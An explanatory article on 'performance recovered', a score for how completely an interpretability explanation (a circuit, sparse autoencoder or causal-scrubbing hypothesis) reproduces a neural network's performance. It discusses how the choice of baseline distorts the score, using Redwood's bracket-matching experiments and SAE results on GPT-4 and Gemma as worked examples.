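# Performance recovered as a measure of how complete an explanation of a neural network is

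## How performance recovered is calculated

Performance recovered is a score for explanations of neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose settings a computer adjusts, over many examples, until the function does some task well. Nobody writes down the function's steps in advance, so researchers have to work them out from the finished network, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Their explanation might be that a few particular parts do the task, or that a layer's output is a sum of recognisable pieces. To check an explanation, they often replace part of the network with it, run the rest as usual, and report what fraction of the lost performance comes back.

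The test is possible because a network computes in stages. The input might be a sentence split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each component takes in numbers produced by earlier components and outputs a vector, called its activation, which later components use. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the main components are attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. A researcher can replace any component's activation with a different vector during a run, and later components will compute from the replacement. If the explanation correctly identifies what information matters in the activation, a replacement that preserves that information should reduce performance only slightly.

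### What stands in for what

Researchers score three kinds of explanation this way. One is a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. The task was to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, Mary. They settled on a circuit of 26 heads. To score it, they overwrote the other attention heads with uninformative values and measured how strongly the model still favoured the right name.

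A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) write this in *Towards Monosemanticity* as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where x is the activation, b a fixed offset, each d a direction, and each f(x) the strength of that direction on the present input, which for most directions is zero. The hope is that a person can put a name to each direction ("Arabic script" is one of theirs). For the test, the rebuilt activation goes into the network in place of the real one. A transcoder is a close relative. It is a sparse network that learns to imitate what a layer computes from its input, so it replaces the layer's calculation as well as the result.

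The remaining kind of explanation is a hypothesis about what each part computes. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a small example in which a network takes in three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, D combines the two checks with an "or", and component C and the third number are irrelevant. If so, A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. C's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run, and measures the performance that remains.

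### What goes into the gap

Ablation replaces the activation of a component that the explanation treats as irrelevant, to remove the information it carried. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation, or resampling, uses the activation that the network produced on another input. Counterfactual ablation is resampling with an input that matches the original except in the detail that matters for the task, such as the same sentence with different names. Noise ablation corrupts the activation, or the input, with random numbers. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024) proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, uses a learned constant that does the least possible damage. Patching is the broader term for inserting an activation from one run of the network into another.

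These methods give different results because they remove different information and disrupt later components to different degrees. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the name task, Li and Janson found that replacing the output with zeros did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the optimal constant.

### What counts as performance

Loss is the penalty that training reduces. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a body of text. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the network's top answer is correct. Loss can change even when accuracy doesn't, because it also depends on how confident the network is in the correct answer.

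The logit difference suits tasks with one correct and one wrong candidate. A logit is the raw score a network gives to a possible answer before it converts scores to probabilities, and the logit difference is the correct answer's score minus the wrong one's. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on the name task. A difference of d means the correct answer is e^d times as probable as the wrong one, so a difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable.

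KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution over outputs differs from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. It can be calculated without specifying a correct answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, scores circuits by the KL divergence between the full model's and the circuit's predictions at the last position in the text.

### The formula

Whatever the measure, the score has the same form:

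R = (replaced − baseline) / (original − baseline)

Here "original" is the performance of the untouched network, "replaced" is the performance with the explanation substituted in, and "baseline" is the performance in the condition the researchers chose to count as 0 percent. When performance is measured by loss, R is called loss recovered. Lower loss is better, so both differences are negative and the signs cancel.

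R is expressed as a percentage, but it can fall below 0 or rise above 100. It exceeds 100 percent whenever the network does better with the stand-in than without it. This can easily happen, because networks contain components that lower the score on the task being studied. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes how language models pick up a labelling scheme from examples in the prompt. It reports about two dozen attention heads that suppress the most recent label, and removing them nearly tripled the model's margin in favour of the right answer. A circuit without those heads could score far above 100 percent because it leaves out something the network does.

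R drops below zero when the stand-in does worse than the baseline. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a faithfulness score of −0.85 for a GPT-2 circuit on sentences with three people, the same type of sentence that an automatic search had used to find the circuit. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes its percentage as "not very meaningful as a fraction" and treats it as an aid for comparing losses.

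KL divergence behaves differently. The original network lies at distance zero from itself, so the formula reduces to

R = 1 − KL(replaced) / KL(baseline)

which can never exceed 100 percent. A stand-in that answers better than the original gains on accuracy and loses on this measure, because its outputs have moved away from the network that it is supposed to explain.

The same explanation of the same network can get very different values of R depending on the baseline, which usually receives too little scrutiny. Suppose a language model answers yes-or-no questions with 95 percent accuracy, and its accuracy falls to 80 percent when an explanation stands in for one layer. If zeroing the layer makes the model produce mostly unrelated words, so that it is right only 5 percent of the time, then R measured from that baseline is 75/90, or 83 percent. If the baseline is instead the 50 percent accuracy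 expected from a coin toss, R is 30/45, or 67 percent. If 70 percent of the correct answers are "yes", then always answering "yes" gets 70 percent, and with that baseline R is 10/25, or 40 percent.

The baseline is sometimes implicit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the usual score for the name task as the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, with no baseline subtracted. This is the general formula with the baseline set at a logit difference of zero, where the two names are equally likely. A negative score means the circuit ranks the wrong name higher.

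### Where the score came from

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) used an early version of this measure on image and text classifiers in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They explained a classifier by a handful of "concepts", each a direction in the space of activations at one layer. They measured how strongly each concept was present in an input, trained a small network to reconstruct the full activation from those measurements, and fed the result to the rest of the classifier. To calculate their completeness score, they subtracted the accuracy of random guessing from both the resulting accuracy and the original accuracy, then divided the first difference by the second. Four concepts scored 0.97 on a film review classifier that was right 90 percent of the time. If guessing "positive" or "negative" at random is right 50 percent of the time, the classifier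 was about 89 percent accurate using only the four concepts.

The same paper warns against reading the score as the share of parts found. If a model's output flips whenever any one of its yes-or-no inputs flips, someone who knows all but one of the inputs can predict the output no better than a coin toss. An explanation with all but one of the concepts therefore scores 0, and adding the last concept raises the score to 1.

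Researchers studying mechanisms then adopted the ratio. Redwood Research used it in 2022 to grade hypotheses, with shuffled labels as the baseline. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues used it to grade SAEs, with a zeroed layer as the baseline. Researchers now routinely report it for SAEs, and it is one of the eight measures in the benchmark *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025).

### Three claims behind one number

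A high R is direct evidence that the stand-in's outputs are about as good as the original's on the tested inputs. Readers also tend to take it as support for the claims that the explanation leaves out nothing important and that the mechanism it describes is the one the intact network uses. These two claims need different evidence, and Wang and colleagues separated some of it in their three criteria for a circuit. M denotes the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference on the task.

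Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside the circuit is replaced. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) measures it by |F(M) − F(C)|, the gap between the model's average score and the circuit's, which should be small. The gap for its circuit was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the paper reports that the circuit achieves 87 percent of the model's performance. Because F is an average, a circuit can match the model's score and still disagree with it on individual sentences. Even agreement on a given sentence is weak evidence that the circuit works the way the model does, because, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out, the circuit could compute a vastly different function that coincides with the model's at that point.

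Completeness is the requirement that the circuit include everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model runs two identical sub-circuits side by side and answers correctly if either one succeeds. One of them alone is perfectly faithful, yet it is half the story. To catch such cases, Wang and colleagues remove the same set of components K from the circuit and from the full model, and compare what is left:

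|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This should be small for every possible K inside the circuit. In the example, if K is the whole sub-circuit that the researcher found, removing it leaves the circuit empty, so the circuit fails. The full model still works because it has the other copy. GPT-2 small has spare parts of roughly this kind. When the researchers knocked out all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying.

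The number of possible sets K grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, too quickly to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But a search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the gap reached 3.09, nearly the full 3.56, even though the circuit had scored 87 percent.

Many later papers use a test that takes less compute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) removes the entire circuit and applies the general formula to what remains, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. This checks only the case where K is the whole circuit. "Completeness" now refers to at least three quantities, since the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues is closer to what circuit researchers call faithfulness. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) uses "kill" rather than "completeness" for the damage done by patching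 the circuit itself. It argues for reporting both faithfulness and kill because faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, which may differ from how much the intact model depends on that circuit.

Minimality requires that the circuit contain nothing irrelevant. For each component v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other components such that removing v clearly changes F once K has been removed. Removing K first accounts for redundancy, since removing v may have little effect while another component that does the same job remains. Every head in the GPT-2 circuit passed this test, though for some the change was as little as 1 percent of the original logit difference.

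These criteria don't test researchers' descriptions of each part, so a circuit could be faithful, complete and minimal even if researchers were wrong about what its heads compute. Faithfulness also doesn't single out one circuit, because two different circuits can both preserve a model's performance on the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this "circuit non-uniqueness", and in its strong form the two circuits barely overlap.

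Causal scrubbing comes closer to testing the mechanism, because the description determines which swaps are allowed. But Redwood Research acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. If every test sentence mentions either both France and Paris or neither, a component that detects "France" will get the same score when it is described as a detector of "Paris".

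## A bracket-matching network whose explanation scored 72 to 93 percent

Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that judges whether brackets balance, meaning that every opening bracket has its own closing bracket somewhere after it. "(())" and "()()" balance, but "())(" does not, even though it has two brackets of each kind. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues scored a series of hypotheses about how this network works, and these recovered between 72 and 93 percent of the loss. A program that always gave the same answer would have scored 87 percent.

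The network has three layers with two attention heads each, and it takes strings of up to 40 brackets. It gives its answer at a marker before the first bracket, so information about the whole string has to reach that position. The researchers tested it only on randomly generated strings with an even number of brackets, about 26 percent of which were balanced. Its loss on these strings was 0.0003 and its accuracy was 99.99 percent. They left out deliberately tricky strings because the network does poorly on them, and it is easier to explain a behaviour that a network has.

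### The hypothesised algorithm

A person could check a string by reading it from right to left and keeping a running total, adding one at each closing bracket and subtracting one at each opening bracket. The string balances if it passes two tests. The equal-count test requires the total to end at zero, so the string must have as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting test, which Redwood calls the horizon test, requires the total never to drop below zero, so every opening bracket must have a matching closing bracket to its right. The string "())(" passes the equal-count test but fails the nesting test immediately, because its rightmost bracket is an opening one.

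Redwood hypothesized that the network does nearly this, but with proportions instead of a running total. Let pᵢ be the proportion of opening brackets among the brackets from position i to the end of the string. The equal-count test is then p₁ = 0.5, and the nesting test is pᵢ ≤ 0.5 at every position.

Earlier, unpublished work had suggested what the parts of the network do. Head 0.0 (the number before the point is the layer, counting from zero) spreads its attention roughly evenly over the current bracket and all later ones. Opening and closing brackets push its output in almost exactly opposite directions, so the output encodes pᵢ. The MLPs in the first two layers turn these proportions into yes-or-no results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the equal-count result to the position where the network produces its answer, and head 2.1 carries the nesting result there.

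There were already signs that this explanation was incomplete. The researchers estimated how far head 2.0 by itself pushed the answer towards "balanced" or "unbalanced". On strings that failed only the nesting test, it pushed towards "unbalanced" about half the time, whereas a head that only compared counts would have treated all of these strings as balanced.

### How the swaps work

The simplest hypothesis that Chan and colleagues scored covers only the last step. Under this hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 supply the equal-count result, head 2.1 supplies the nesting result, the network outputs "balanced" if both are positive, and nothing else that feeds directly into the output matters.

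To test the hypothesis, causal scrubbing picks a reference string, such as "(())". The algorithm uses this string only to work out which swaps the hypothesis allows and to look up the correct answer, and never runs the network on it. Since "(())" passes both tests, the activation of head 1.0 can come from any string with equal counts, say "())(", and that of head 2.0 from another, say ")()(". The activation of head 2.1 can come from any string that passes the nesting test, say "()))". Everything else that feeds into the answer comes from a random string. None of the three example strings balances, but if the hypothesis is right, the network should still output "balanced" when it combines these activations.

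Chan and colleagues did this for 2,000 samples from a pool of 100,000 strings and averaged the loss. They preferred swapping activations to replacing them with zeros or averages, partly because the network produces each swapped-in activation on some input.

A more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps. Suppose the hypothesis adds that head 1.0 gets the count from head 0.0. The string that supplied head 1.0's activation then becomes a new reference, and head 0.0's activation comes from another string that has the same count as the reference. The algorithm works backwards like this until it reaches the inputs. If the added detail is wrong, some of the new swaps will usually damage the answer and raise the loss.

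### What the hypotheses scored

Shuffling the correct labels among the strings, which set the 0 percent baseline, raised the loss from 0.0003 to 4.30.

The simplest hypothesis recovered 88 percent of the performance, with a loss of 0.52, but it was wrong about heads 1.0 and 2.0. These heads compare counts and also check whether the first bracket is an opening one. In the example above, ")()(" has equal counts but starts with a closing bracket, so head 2.0 pushes towards "unbalanced" when the hypothesis predicts the opposite. The researchers added the opening-bracket check to the hypothesis, which stopped strings like this from standing in for balanced ones. The loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65, and the score rose to 93 percent.

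The mistaken version still scored 88 percent because most strings that fail one version of the test also fail the other, so most of the swaps did not hurt performance. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that someone who saw only the 88 percent score would not have known the hypothesis needed fixing. They expect all their claims to miss some nuance in the same way.

The next version of the explanation added that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the count from head 0.0's output at the first bracket. It scored 88 percent. As a check, they replaced that output with one from a random string, as if head 0.0 didn't matter here, and the score only fell to 84 percent. A central claim about where the network counts therefore accounted for just four points. Replacing head 0.0's output with a formula based on p, and letting the formula's errors vary at random, left the score at 88 percent.

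The nesting test was harder to explain. The hypothesis was that head 2.1 detects a failure at each position separately, so causal scrubbing filled each position from a different string that agreed with the reference there. This scored 77 percent, and almost all of the drop in performance came from balanced strings that the network now rejected. Head 2.1 reacts to a failure anywhere, and some of the swapped-in activations carried hints of imbalance that the hypothesis had missed. With up to 40 separate swaps, even rare errors add up. If each swap had a 2 percent chance of causing a false alarm, a string with 40 swaps would have a 55 percent chance of at least one.

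The score fell short partly because head 0.0 also puts some attention on earlier brackets. The researchers adjusted the proportions to allow for this, and the score rose to 84 percent.

Chan and colleagues also got 84 percent without the adjustment, for a reason they consider illegitimate. They split the input to head 2.1 into several terms and made a more specific claim about each, which should have made the hypothesis harder to satisfy. But the terms now came from different strings, and mixing them obscured some of the unexplained hints of imbalance. The more specific hypothesis also allows all the terms to come from the same string, and that test gives 77 percent again. They suggest letting an adversary choose among the swaps a hypothesis allows, so that a lucky choice can't raise its score.

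Finally, they combined the detailed account of the count, including the formula, with the adjusted account of nesting. The combined loss was 1.22, roughly the sum of the two separate losses, 0.53 and 0.68. The most complete explanation of the network therefore had the lowest score, 72 percent.

### A constant guess scores 87 percent

The original post did not compare these losses with a constant guess, but a member of the team did so afterwards in a comment. Imagine a program that ignores the brackets and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26 percent, which is the share of strings that balance. Its loss is −ln 0.26, or 1.35, on a balanced string and −ln 0.74, or 0.30, on an unbalanced one. On average this is

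0.26 × 1.35 + 0.74 × 0.30 = 0.573

and the formula for loss recovered gives

R = (0.573 − 4.30) / (0.0003 − 4.30) = 0.87

The simplest hypothesis, at 88 percent, barely beats the constant guess. Its loss of 0.52 is 0.05 lower, and the standard error on the estimate is 0.04. The complete explanation's loss of 1.22 is more than twice the constant guess's.

The last column of this table shows the scores recalculated with the constant guess as the baseline. The other figures for the hypotheses are from Chan and colleagues.

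| What stands in for the network | Loss | Accuracy | Recovered, shuffled labels as 0% | Recovered, constant guess as 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal-count and nesting tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% | 9% |
| The same, with the opening-bracket check | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| The same, with the count coming from head 0.0 | 0.55 | 87% | 88% | 4% |
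| Opening-bracket version, with nesting checked position by position | 0.97 | 85% | 77% | −69% |
| The same, with adjusted proportions | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| Complete explanation | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 74% | 87% | 0% |

The opening-bracket check adds only five points on the original scale, but it raises the score from 9 to 48 percent when the scale starts at the constant guess. A researcher who had seen 9 percent would probably have kept looking for a mistake.

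Shuffled labels are such a low baseline because the network's probabilities are extreme. Shuffling gives about 38 percent of the strings the wrong label. The average loss is 4.30, so each mislabeled string must add a loss of about 11, which means the network gives the assigned label a probability of about one in 70,000. Because 0 percent is set that low, the range from a constant guess to a perfect explanation takes up only the top 13 points of the scale.

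Redwood knew that shuffled labels give a higher loss than an uninformed but sensible guess. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* says it used them anyway because the aim was to explain why the network makes the guesses it does. Someone with no idea could only propose that the network's outputs are unrelated to its inputs, and shuffling shows how well the network would do if that were true. This baseline is reasonable for that question, since a constant guess would poorly describe a network that is almost always certain. But a reader who sees "88 percent recovered" will probably take it as the share of the network's skill that the researchers understand, and a score used that way should not give credit for knowing how common balanced strings are.

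In the same comment, the team member argued that the 72 percent result was still meaningful. Causal scrubbing uses activations from real runs, so the network remains very confident after the swaps, and its mistakes add a lot to the loss. The commenter expected the network to do much better than a constant guess if its output were rescaled by multiplying the log-odds of "balanced" by one number and adding another, with both chosen to minimise the loss.

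The comment gives no measurement of this, but the accuracy figures support it. With the complete explanation standing in, the network is right on 82 percent of strings, while always answering "unbalanced" is right on 74 percent. If someone kept its yes-or-no answers and attached a confidence of 82 percent to every one, the loss would be

−(0.82 × ln 0.82 + 0.18 × ln 0.18) = 0.47

which beats 0.573. That is 18 percent recovered from the constant guess, instead of −113 percent. So the explanation does preserve some of the information that the network uses, although much less than "72 percent" suggests. Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, replied that results worse than a constant guess need very extensive justification before anyone else should be expected to care about them.

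### False hypotheses that recover everything

The bracket experiments can't show how often causal scrubbing accepts a false hypothesis, because nobody knows exactly what the network computes. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by testing the method on small hand-written programs.

The method often worked well. One program added four digits from left to right, and the researchers tested 24 hypotheses about the order of the additions. The correct order had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and the loss was higher for hypotheses that got more of the intermediate sums wrong. Swapping the first two digits didn't change the loss, because their sum is the same either way.

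Another program had a flaw. It was supposed to add up a list of numbers, but its answer was always 2 too high. The last number in each list was either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and the others were digits from 0 to 9. The researchers tested the false hypothesis that the program ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing therefore replaced that number with the last number from a random list, which had the following effects:

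- In half of the cases the replacement is the same as the original, and the error stays at 2.
- In a quarter, 1 becomes −1. The program's total falls by 2, which cancels the flaw, and the error is 0.
- In a quarter, −1 becomes 1. The total rises by 2, and the error is 4.

The average error is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, the same as before. Shuffled labels gave an average error of 6.0, so the false hypothesis recovers (2 − 6) / (2 − 6), or 100 percent. The swaps improve some answers and worsen others, and these changes offset each other in the average, which Scheurer and colleagues call cancellation.

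Cancellation requires the original model to make mistakes that a swap can correct. Without the flaw, the same swaps would have raised the average error from 0 to 1, and the false hypothesis would have failed the test. The bracket network has almost no loss, so this kind of cancellation can't account for its high scores. Cancellation is a greater risk with language models, since even a good one has a substantial loss on ordinary text.

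*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* has a simpler example of cancellation. The correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The program always returns the first bit, and the false hypothesis is that it returns the second. The post reports a score of 100 percent recovered, but the score is actually undefined. The program is right only half the time, no better than with shuffled labels, so the formula gives 0/0.

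A hypothesis can also give all the right outputs but describe the wrong steps. Scheurer and colleagues wrote a program that takes two numbers from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y. They tested the hypothesis that it checks whether x is greater than y. For positive numbers these conditions are equivalent, so no swap changed the output and the loss was 0, although the program never compares x and y directly. A table listing the right answer for every pair would have passed too.

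This matters if someone uses the explanation to predict what the program will do on new inputs. A reader of the post noted that the two conditions give different results when one number is negative and the other is positive. If x is −1 and y is 2, then 1/x is less than 1/y, but x is not greater than y. The original test could not have revealed this, because all its inputs were positive.

A more detailed hypothesis can help causal scrubbing distinguish between algorithms that produce the same result, such as quicksort and mergesort, which both sort lists. If the hypothesis treats sorting as a single step, causal scrubbing can't tell which algorithm a network uses. But if it breaks quicksort into its intermediate steps and assigns each to a part of the network, a network that uses mergesort should fail the test. The bracket experiments show, however, that small errors in each added detail accumulate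 until even a partly correct explanation scores badly.

### Average or worst case

Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, replied that the method is best thought of as a way to derive a prediction from a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, making all the swaps it allows should leave the average performance unchanged. A true prediction can also follow from a false hypothesis, so unchanged performance doesn't prove the hypothesis, but a change shows that something in it is wrong. Shlegeris regretted that Redwood had instead described the method as a test of hypotheses.

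Shlegeris also suggested scoring a hypothesis by the allowed swaps that make it look worst, much like the adversary in the bracket experiments. A coauthor of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* agreed that using the worst result instead of the average would prevent cancellation, but thought it might be a poorer measure of how wrong a hypothesis is. A single bad swap could give nearly correct and badly mistaken explanations similar scores.

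Another remedy is to measure how much the swaps change the loss on each input, then average the sizes of those changes. In the flawed addition program, the error changes by 2 in half of the cases, so the average size of the change is 1, even though the average error stays the same. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at individual inputs for this reason, and reports that Redwood had started to do so.

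The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defends using the average. Some of what a network does may be noise that makes no difference to its overall performance, and a score that compared every output would penalise an explanation for leaving the noise out. Under such a score, even a network with random settings, which does nothing interesting, would need a detailed explanation. A critic of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* answered that behaviour which looks like noise on the test data may matter on other inputs. This argument is stronger when an explanation is meant to predict how a network will behave in new situations. The average is adequate for explaining why the network does well on the data at hand.

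### Redwood's later assessment

In a later review, Shlegeris still called causal scrubbing's metric by far the most reasonable one available, but described the work's main contribution as negative results about interpretability. Partly because of these results, Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months later.

The scores were hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues had noted that they were "not obviously good or bad, only better or worse relative to others". A few months after publication, a member of the project commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The commenter could not tell whether the explanations were basically wrong or mostly right but missing some minor factors, and called the earlier confidence about this a substantial mistake.

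The same comment suggests that it would have been tempting to call an explanation that scored 95 percent basically correct. For the bracket network, a score of 95 percent with shuffled labels as the baseline corresponds to a loss of about 0.22. With a constant guess as the baseline, the same loss scores only 62 percent. The commenter proposed using the scores to search for explanations, but judging the explanations by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network or telling apart the mechanisms it uses.

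## Sparse autoencoders that recover most of a language model's loss

Shuffled labels were such a low baseline for the bracket network that a constant guess scored 87 percent. The usual baseline for SAEs in language models is also too low. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on GPT-4 that recovers 98.2 percent of the loss. With this SAE in place, GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computation.

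### How an SAE gets its score

To score an SAE, researchers run the language model as usual up to the point where the SAE belongs. There the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at each token position, and the run continues. Researchers call this splicing the SAE into the model. They average the loss over a large sample of text, do the same for the untouched model and for the model with zeros in place of the activation, and calculate

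loss recovered = (zero-ablated loss − spliced loss) / (zero-ablated loss − original loss)

An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0 percent, and one that copies its input exactly scores 100 percent.

The SAE receives the real activation, which the earlier layers compute as usual. The score measures how much of the useful information in that activation survives when only a few of the SAE's learned directions, called features, can be active at a time. It doesn't test any explanation of how the earlier layers produced that information.

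An SAE with no limit on its active features could easily copy its input, so researchers report the score alongside the average number of active features. Even a strict limit on that number allows uninformative solutions. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE could give every possible activation its own direction. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, without helping anyone understand the model.

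### What zeroing destroys

Many SAEs work on the residual stream, a running total with one vector per token position. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. Earlier layers can pass information to later ones only through this stream, so zeroing it halfway through the model deletes all the information from the earlier layers, including which words are in the text.

Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss with the SAE is 3, and the loss with a zeroed residual stream is 13. The score is

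(13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 10/11 = 91 percent

although the SAE has added a full unit of loss. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of e^−2, or 14 percent. At a loss of 3 it gives only 5 percent. Real SAEs can have very similar numbers. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, list one for the middle of Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with losses of 1.97, 2.93 and 11.68. It scores 90 percent.

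Zeroing a model's activations can produce a higher loss than giving every token the same probability. Google's Gemma-7B chooses from about 256,000 tokens, so equal probabilities would give a loss of ln 256,000, or 12.45. Zeroing the residual stream after the last layer produces almost exactly this loss. Zeroing it at layer 13 raises the loss to 30.36, because the remaining layers still make predictions, and these give the correct token far less than an equal share of the probability. One SAE at layer 13 recovers 97 percent of the loss measured against that baseline, but 91 percent measured against equal probabilities. Equal probabilities are themselves a weak baseline, since predicting tokens by how common they are would give a lower loss.

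Zeroing the output of a single layer usually raises the loss much less, because the residual stream still carries the other layers' outputs. This table shows four of the SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on Gemma-7B.

| Activation replaced | Original loss | Loss with the SAE | Loss with zeros | Loss recovered | Loss added by the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 2.54 | 3.44 | 30.36 | 97% | 0.90 |
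| MLP output, layer 13 | 2.54 | 2.56 | 2.59 | 51% | 0.02 |
| MLP output, layer 27 | 2.54 | 3.71 | 26.11 | 95% | 1.17 |
| Attention output, layer 27 | 2.54 | 2.43 | 3.08 | 121% | −0.11 |

At layer 13, the SAE for the MLP output scores 51 percent but adds only about one fortieth as much loss as the residual stream SAE that scores 97 percent. Removing this MLP's output barely raises the model's loss on ordinary text, so there is little loss to recover. Removing the output of the layer 27 MLP raises the loss far more, so an SAE there can add more than one unit of loss and still score 95 percent.

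In the last row, the average number of active features per token rounds to zero, so the SAE outputs little more than its fixed offset, the b in the formula for an SAE. It still scores 121 percent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that replacing this activation with its average lowers the loss on their text, which differs from Gemma's training text. An SAE for the MLP output at layer 6 averages 0.2 active features per token and scores 42 percent, and most of that score probably comes from the offset too.

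### Converting lost loss into training compute

A unit of loss doesn't always represent the same amount of ability. Early in training, a language model learns which words are common and which often follow each other, and its loss falls quickly. Later improvements depend on rarer facts and subtler patterns, so each further reduction of the same size takes more compute.

Suppose, for example, that no model can get below a loss of 1.5, because text is partly unpredictable, and that each tenfold increase in compute removes 30 percent of the loss above that floor. Lowering the loss from 5.5 to 5.0 then takes about 2.4 times the compute, while lowering it from 2.5 to 2.0 takes almost 90 times. For the model with losses of 2, 3 and 13, an SAE that scores 91 percent would only match a model trained with about a thousandth of the original compute. To match a model trained with a tenth of the compute,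 the SAE would have to lower the loss to 2.21, a score of 98 percent.

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the model. Replacing the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, a figure they give in a footnote "for completeness". They argue that zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a very poor explanation can score well. As a more natural measure, they propose the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place. That was 10 percent of GPT-4's training compute.

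This is still a measure of performance. It doesn't mean that the SAE found 10 percent of GPT-4's features. Two models with the same average loss can also fail on different text, so the damaged GPT-4 may not have the same abilities as a smaller model.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, made a similar comparison for Pythia-160M, whose developers released copies saved at many stages of training. An SAE on the residual stream at the sixth layer raised the loss to about that of a copy that had seen 10 percent of the training data. With a transcoder in place of that layer's MLP, the model matched the loss of a copy that had seen 25 percent. Both figures are for a single replacement, but tracing features through several layers requires several SAEs at once, and the increases in loss can add up.

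A compute figure for a single layer is also hard to interpret without a baseline. When Paulo and Belrose set the output of the same MLP to zero, the model did roughly as well as a copy trained on 10 to 15 percent of the data. The transcoder's 25 percent is less impressive compared with that baseline.

Another drawback is that the measure can't be calculated from an SAE and its language model alone. Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the gated SAE paper, objected that it also requires knowing how smaller models perform. This is less of a problem for a developer that has already trained a series of models of different sizes.

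### Other scales, and the case for zeros

Using the mean activation as the baseline, instead of zeros, would remove most of the credit for the fixed offset, and it usually disrupts the residual stream less. But the score would then depend on which text is used to compute the mean. The formula also fails where the mean gives a lower loss than the real activation, as it does for the attention output at layer 27.

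Researchers can avoid choosing a baseline by reporting the increase in loss, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) calls the splice cost. This measure makes it easy to compare SAEs at different layers of one model. It is less useful for comparing different models, because an increase of 0.1 may undo far more training in a strong model than in a weak one.

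KL divergence can detect changes that don't affect the loss. Suppose the original model gives the right word a probability of 40 percent and divides the rest among other sensible words. If the spliced model also gives the right word 40 percent but divides the rest among nonsense words, the loss is unchanged and the score is 100 percent, but the KL divergence would be large. Like the loss, KL divergence doesn't translate directly into ability, since a strong model might lose much of what it has learned and still predict most common words correctly.

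Some researchers compare the reconstruction directly with the original activation, without running the rest of the model. They report the variance explained, which is the share of the activation's variation around its average that the SAE reproduces. Delisle and Tan found that this measure also has a scale problem. In the middle layers of many language models, a few extremely large values make most of the variation lie along a single direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction accounts for about 99.9 percent of the variance, so an SAE can get a very high score by reconstructing it well. Their SAE explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance in all other directions.

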